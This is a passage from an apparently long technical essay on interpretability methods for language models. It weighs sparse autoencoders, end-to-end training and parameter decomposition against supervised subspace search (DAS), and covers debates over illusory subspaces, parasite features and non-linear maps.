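Still, NDM makes selection much easier. Choosing one of 13 subspaces takes less than 4 bits, compared with 14 bits for one of 16,384 latents, so a few labelled examples might be enough. An analyst could then run DAS inside the chosen subspace, where it would have far fewer parameters to fit. This hybrid would be supervised, but it might need less data than DAS on the whole activation.

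### Training on the model's output

All objectives that use only activations have trouble telling which parts of an activation the model uses. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, address this by training an SAE on its effect on the output. They replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, let the frozen model finish, and compare the result with the model's normal output. In simplified notation, the loss is

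loss = KL(output with the SAE, normal output) + λ‖z‖₁

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The loss contains no reconstruction error, so the SAE can ignore any part of the activation that doesn't affect the next-token prediction.

In GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE needed about 69 active latents per token to limit the damage to the model's predictions to a given level, while an end-to-end SAE needed about 28. With the same number of active latents, end-to-end SAEs caused less than 45% as much damage.

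But end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds learned quite different latents. Apparently many dictionaries can preserve the output, some by sending the computation along a path the model doesn't normally use. To prevent this, Braun and colleagues added a penalty on differences between the later layers' activations and their normal values. The resulting SAEs were consistent across seeds and nearly as efficient, using about 37 active latents and doing slightly less damage. Training either kind took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training an ordinary SAE.

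The end-to-end SAE objective should help with rare variables that strongly affect the output, such as the answer position, because a feature's importance under this objective depends on both how often it occurs and how much it changes the predictions when it does.

Matching the model's output doesn't solve the problem of combined features. In the example with red and blue squares and circles, separate latents for colour and shape preserve the output perfectly, but so do latents for combinations such as "red square". The KL divergence is zero either way, so the sparsity penalty still favours the combinations. The output shows that colour and shape both matter, but not that an analyst wants to change one without the other. That information requires counterfactual pairs, which DAS trains on.

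Ordinary SAEs also preserve the output better as they grow. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents fixed, reconstruction error and KL divergence follow a power law in dictionary size. Later work, including *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), has used end-to-end training as a comparison method, but reconstruction is still the usual way to train SAEs.

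### From activations to weights

A model's weights contain information that its activations lack, because they determine what later layers read. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far its input points along v and writes that amount of u into the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes such a piece as a mechanism that reads and writes, together with a function that determines which tokens it matters on. Training optimizes for needing only a few pieces to reproduce the model's behaviour on any one input.

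This could resolve the example with colours and shapes. Suppose a later layer responds to red objects whatever their shape, through the matrix W = u·redᵀ. A single piece that responds to "red" reproduces this matrix exactly. A piece that responds to "red square" would also respond to blue squares, so other pieces would have to cancel the error. The weights therefore favour a separate direction for red, even though the activations alone favoured the combined latent. This answers part of Apollo Research's objection to studying activations in isolation.

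Early versions of the method worked mainly on toy models. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended one version to transformers and found pieces of GPT-2 small that correspond to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) has the largest result so far among these papers. It decomposed all 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, including the attention layers, which SAEs have struggled with. Training began with 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these, or about 2%, at each token position. In a post on the paper, the researchers call the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. Gemma-2 2B, one of the models in MIB, has nearly 40 times as many parameters as the model they decomposed.

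Whether parameter decomposition would narrow the gap on MIB depends on the target. If the model has weights that read the position of the correct option separately from its letter, the objective favors isolating that direction, even without labels. The analyst would still have to find it among thousands of pieces, perhaps spread over several layers. If the model handles position and letter together, no decomposition of its weights should separate them, and a subspace that DAS finds for position alone might not be one the model normally uses.

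## Is supervised subspace search a sound standard to match?

A high IIA shows that swapping the contents of a DAS subspace changes the output as intended, but not that the model itself stores the variable there. A dictionary shouldn't have to match a DAS result that gives no information about the model's own computation.

### A subspace that works for the wrong reason

A swap along a direction can change the output only if the two inputs have different values along it and later layers respond to it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) pointed out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated directions: a disconnected one, which tracks the variable but has no effect on later layers, and a dormant one, which could affect the output but stays constant on normal inputs.

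Their toy example fits in two dimensions. Suppose a component of a network has the activation (h₁, h₂). The first number equals the target variable x, which is −1 or +1, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0. The variable reaches the output by a route that bypasses the component, and the output is

y = x + 2h₂

Since h₂ is 0, the output is just x, and the network would work equally well without the component.

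Now take a base with x = −1 and a counterfactual with x = +1, so the activations are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Swapping h₁ alone leaves the output at −1, because nothing reads h₁. Swapping h₂ alone replaces 0 with 0. But a swap along the diagonal u = (1, 1)/√2 gives

(−1, 0) + uuᵀ(2, 0) = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the output is −1 + 2 = 1, as if x had changed. The swap gives the right answer for every other pair too. DAS would therefore reach an IIA of 100% on a component that plays no part in the computation.

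Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, using the sentences in which John gives Mary a drink and the correct next word is "Mary". They ran DAS with one dimension in an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately, to find whether the repeated name came first or second. This MLP has 3,072 hidden activations, but its output to the residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation space can't affect its output. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. They also ran DAS on the residual stream after the same layer for comparison.

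The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the swap.

| Part swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
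| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP has learned.

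DAS did much better on the residual stream, where its direction had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that the three name-copying attention heads are most sensitive to. (Every direction in the residual stream is read by some later layer, so "disconnected" in the table means not read by those three heads.) Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS on the residual stream, where no information at that token position can bypass the swap, and checking the result by means other than its effect on the output. MIB's comparisons also use the residual stream, so this version of the problem probably doesn't explain DAS's lead on MIB.

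### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part, because activations vary in many ways that the next layer ignores.

They illustrate this with the full toy network, in which a third neuron, h₃, also carries x to the output, so that y = 2h₂ + h₃. Both sides accept h₃ as a faithful location for x. Yet raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), overlaps with a direction that has no effect. Removing every component that has no effect leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap along this remainder has only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject the faithful direction as well.

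This calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. An ordinary interchange intervention uses directions of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives the swap its full effect. The same is true of the misleading diagonal. The toy network outputs a single number, so removing all the ineffective directions leaves only one, and both candidates reduce to it. The test therefore can't distinguish a faithful direction from a misleading one in this network. The general point about overlap doesn't depend on the 20% figure.

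Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The swap in the MLP changed only about 4% of answers, which they would call a failure to find anything. They add that a shift in preference can look large but mean little. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers it to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about half, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that such shifts matter, because several components often contribute to one signal and three shifts of this size would change the answer.

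In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that this tests only whether a swap can make the model return the other answer. Like any other learned model, DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples.

The two sides partly agree. Wu and colleagues reproduced both main results, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, but they still regard directions like the one in the MLP as facts about how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between misleading and faithful directions depends on treating MLPs and attention heads as separate units, because rotating the toy network's neurons makes the misleading direction look faithful. But they argue that nearly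 every MLP between two communicating components will contain a working direction, and they find it implausible that all of these MLPs take part in the task.

### Parasite features

The advice to use the residual stream may not be enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of the problem, which requires only one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, with no causal connection between them in the model. Later layers don't have to ignore the separating direction, which may well have a real use in some other task.

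Ordinary DAS has some protection against this. If the difference between the two activations, x′ − x, has no component along the steering direction, a swap of the form UUᵀ(x′ − x) can move the activation along that direction by at most half the length of x′ − x, however many dimensions the subspace has. A rotation then can't produce an effect that requires a larger movement. The diagonal in the toy example reaches this limit, with a difference of length 2 and a movement of 1.

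Sutter and colleagues remove this limit by applying a linear map, which can stretch the movement by any factor, to two of the rotated coordinates. They prove that such a map exists whenever the inputs are separated enough relative to the required push. They also prove a version for pure rotations, under stricter conditions.

To test this, they invented a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. In the residual stream of Pythia-1B, they found a direction along which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb's number. Pure rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

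Their other example is the carry in two-digit addition, one of the targets in MIB. With the extra linear map, they could control the carry in Llama-3.1 8B. But when they deleted the two-dimensional subspace they had used to control it, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1% on average. Models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence rather than proof that the model doesn't need the subspace. They could also use the same carry information to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry never does.

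The geometry of the plane is another check. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to different points in the plane and recorded how the output changed. For the carry and the invented grammar rule, the direction that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned.

This weakens DAS as a standard, because some of its lead over SAEs could come from its freedom to choose directions that produce the desired output rather than from a better description of the model. Sutter and colleagues suspect that SAEs could have the same problem, since a single latent could also combine a separating direction with an unrelated steering direction.

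### What happens without the linear restriction

If a variable isn't stored in a linear subspace, the obvious remedy is to let DAS use non-linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that without any restriction on the map, this makes the search meaningless, because any algorithm that solves a task can then be matched to any network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

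1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption, that every activation identifies its input. Given this, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect look up the two inputs, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and output an activation that produces this answer. The map then does the computation that the analyst attributes to the network. The third assumption can fail in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice.

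The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. One experiment used a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. Linear maps did much worse in its third layer than in the earlier ones, which seems to show where the network stores the two comparisons. This apparent finding disappeared with non-linear maps, which had almost perfect IIA in all three layers. The most complex maps reached more than 80% IIA even on a network with random weights.

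On the sentences about Mary and John, non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn this task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had almost perfect IIA at every stage of the model's training. The IIA of linear maps followed the model's own accuracy much more closely, though it was sometimes higher.

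Restricting DAS to linear subspaces avoids the theorem but assumes that networks store information linearly. A low IIA score could mean either that the variable is absent or that the model stores it non-linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store information non-linearly, with a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's magnitude. Papers disagree about how serious this problem is for large models. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites growing evidence of non-linear storage, whereas *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

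SAEs also assume that activations are sums of directions. Both methods could fail on a variable stored non-linearly, and a tie between them would mean little in that case.

### Do the subspaces work on new data?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem and still defends the framework behind DAS. It holds that a network implements an algorithm if a suitable map exists, but that the implementation explains something only if it helps predict what the network will do in new cases. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. If the child has learned the general rule, the ability should carry over to arrows pointing up and down, and an explanation that works only for the shapes and faces used in the experiment would leave out what the child learned.

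Some non-linear maps fail this test. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, IIA was low on test sentences that used different names from the training sentences. New pairs built from the same names wouldn't have revealed this. The definition of IIA in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* already requires new intervention data, but those data can closely resemble the training pairs.

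Linear subspaces have a mixed record. Makelov and colleagues found a residual stream direction that worked with new names and sentence templates, but they also saw overfitting when the training data contained few names. Wu and colleagues report an IIA of around 85% for a reasoning task in Alpaca, an instruction-tuned language model, even on inputs unlike the training data.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026) searched for the carry in four-digit addition, using the version of DAS that learns the size of its subspace. It trained on 1,024 pairs in which the right swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. The learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, yet on 64 new pairs they succeeded in only 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. These failures show that linear DAS can't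 produce a high score for just any variable, at least on carefully controlled new pairs, but they don't show that the models lack a carry variable.

Generalisation to held-out sentences isn't sufficient either. The invented grammar rule also passed this test, because the model separates masculine from feminine subjects in new sentences too. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that even perfect agreement between a network and a causal model under corresponding interventions doesn't by itself determine where the network represents each variable.

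### Finding variables nobody has thought of

Supervised search can't begin until someone proposes a variable. If the model solves the task in a way nobody has considered, researchers can use DAS to reject every variable they propose without getting any indication of the right one.

Peng, Movva and colleagues base their case for SAEs on this difference. SAEs have done badly in tasks such as probing and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept and the method has to act on it. They have done well in tasks where the method has to find the concept. The concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise, as long as the researcher didn't know beforehand that it was the answer.

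They give two main examples. In the first, Movva and colleagues wanted to know which concepts predict how much attention a news headline gets. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the latents that predicted attention, and had a language model describe each one. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful.

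The second example is a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how a language model writes and calculates, using sparse dictionaries closely related to SAEs. The model had to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme, and intervention experiments supported this. When the model added 36 and 59, one latent represented a final digit of 5 and another represented a sum of roughly 40 plus 50, which together gave 95. Few researchers would have proposed those two variables before looking.

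Peng, Movva and colleagues also explain why unreliable latents do less harm in discovery. If a latent leads researchers to hypothesize that headlines about protests get more attention, they can label which headlines are about protests and test the hypothesis without the latent. A probe or an interchange intervention relies on the latent itself, so every input the latent misses counts as an error.

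One objection is that simpler methods can make discoveries too. A researcher can read the inputs on which a model fails, ask a language model for hypotheses, or describe ordinary neurons in words. Smith and colleagues used an SAE latent to find a flaw in their data, but thought they could have found it in other ways. The headline study addresses this objection with baselines that include prompting a language model, topic models, counts of short phrases, and selecting directly from the embeddings without an SAE. But Movva worked on both that study and the position paper, and the result concerns patterns in text, not variables inside a model that is answering a question. The couplet example has no comparison with simpler methods, so it shows that sparse dictionaries can reveal a mechanism, but not that they are the best way to do so.

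Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the most important problems may involve known concepts, in which case success at discovery wouldn't make up for the gap with DAS.

### Could the analyst have the wrong variable?

The addition example gives a concrete form to the defence that an SAE may score badly because the model doesn't use the analyst's variable. If a model adds by combining a final digit with a rough total, a good dictionary might have no latent for the carry, while DAS might still find a direction that changes the tens digit. (Lindsey and colleagues studied a different model from the ones in MIB, so this is only an illustration.)

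Without a test, someone could use the defence to excuse every bad result. Peng, Movva and colleagues don't provide one, but the experiments above suggest three. Each would use a variable on which DAS scores well and the SAE doesn't.

| Test | If the model uses the analyst's variable | If the model uses other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the DAS subspace | The model gets worse at the task | Accuracy hardly changes |
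| Use the DAS subspace on a new kind of question | IIA stays high | IIA probably falls |
| Write a causal model using the SAE's concepts and swap those latents | It predicts the output no better than the analyst's model | It predicts the output well with only a few latents |

The third test matters most, since the first two can discredit the DAS result without showing that the SAE has found anything better. In the addition example, researchers would swap the latent for the final digit between two sums and check that only this digit changes, then do the same for the rough total. If these swaps worked on new sums and swapping the analyst's carry didn't, that would be good evidence that the dictionary had found the variables the model uses. If neither worked, there would be no grounds for saying that the SAE describes the model.

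The defence is plausible for the carry, because deleting the subspace that Sutter and colleagues found did little harm to the model's performance. It is less convincing for the position of the correct answer, where ordinary linear DAS reached an IIA of about 90% in the residual stream of two models. Researchers could check this by training the subspace on the colour questions, then swapping and deleting it on the school science questions. If the swaps still transferred the position and the deletion made the model worse at choosing an option, the analyst's choice of variable would be unlikely to explain the SAE's low score.
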